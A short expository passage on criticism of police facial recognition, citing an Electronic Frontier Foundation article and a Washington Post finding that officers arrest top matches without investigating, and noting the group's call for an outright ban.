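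Critics object partly to what officers do with the results. Guariglia (2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The investigation found that officers routinely arrest the top candidate without investigating first, although police describe a match as only a lead. Guariglia also wants a ban even if the software becomes fully accurate, because the foundation considers police use of it too dangerous in itself. Better cameras and lower error rates would reduce the number of wrong names that reach officers, but would not address that second objection.
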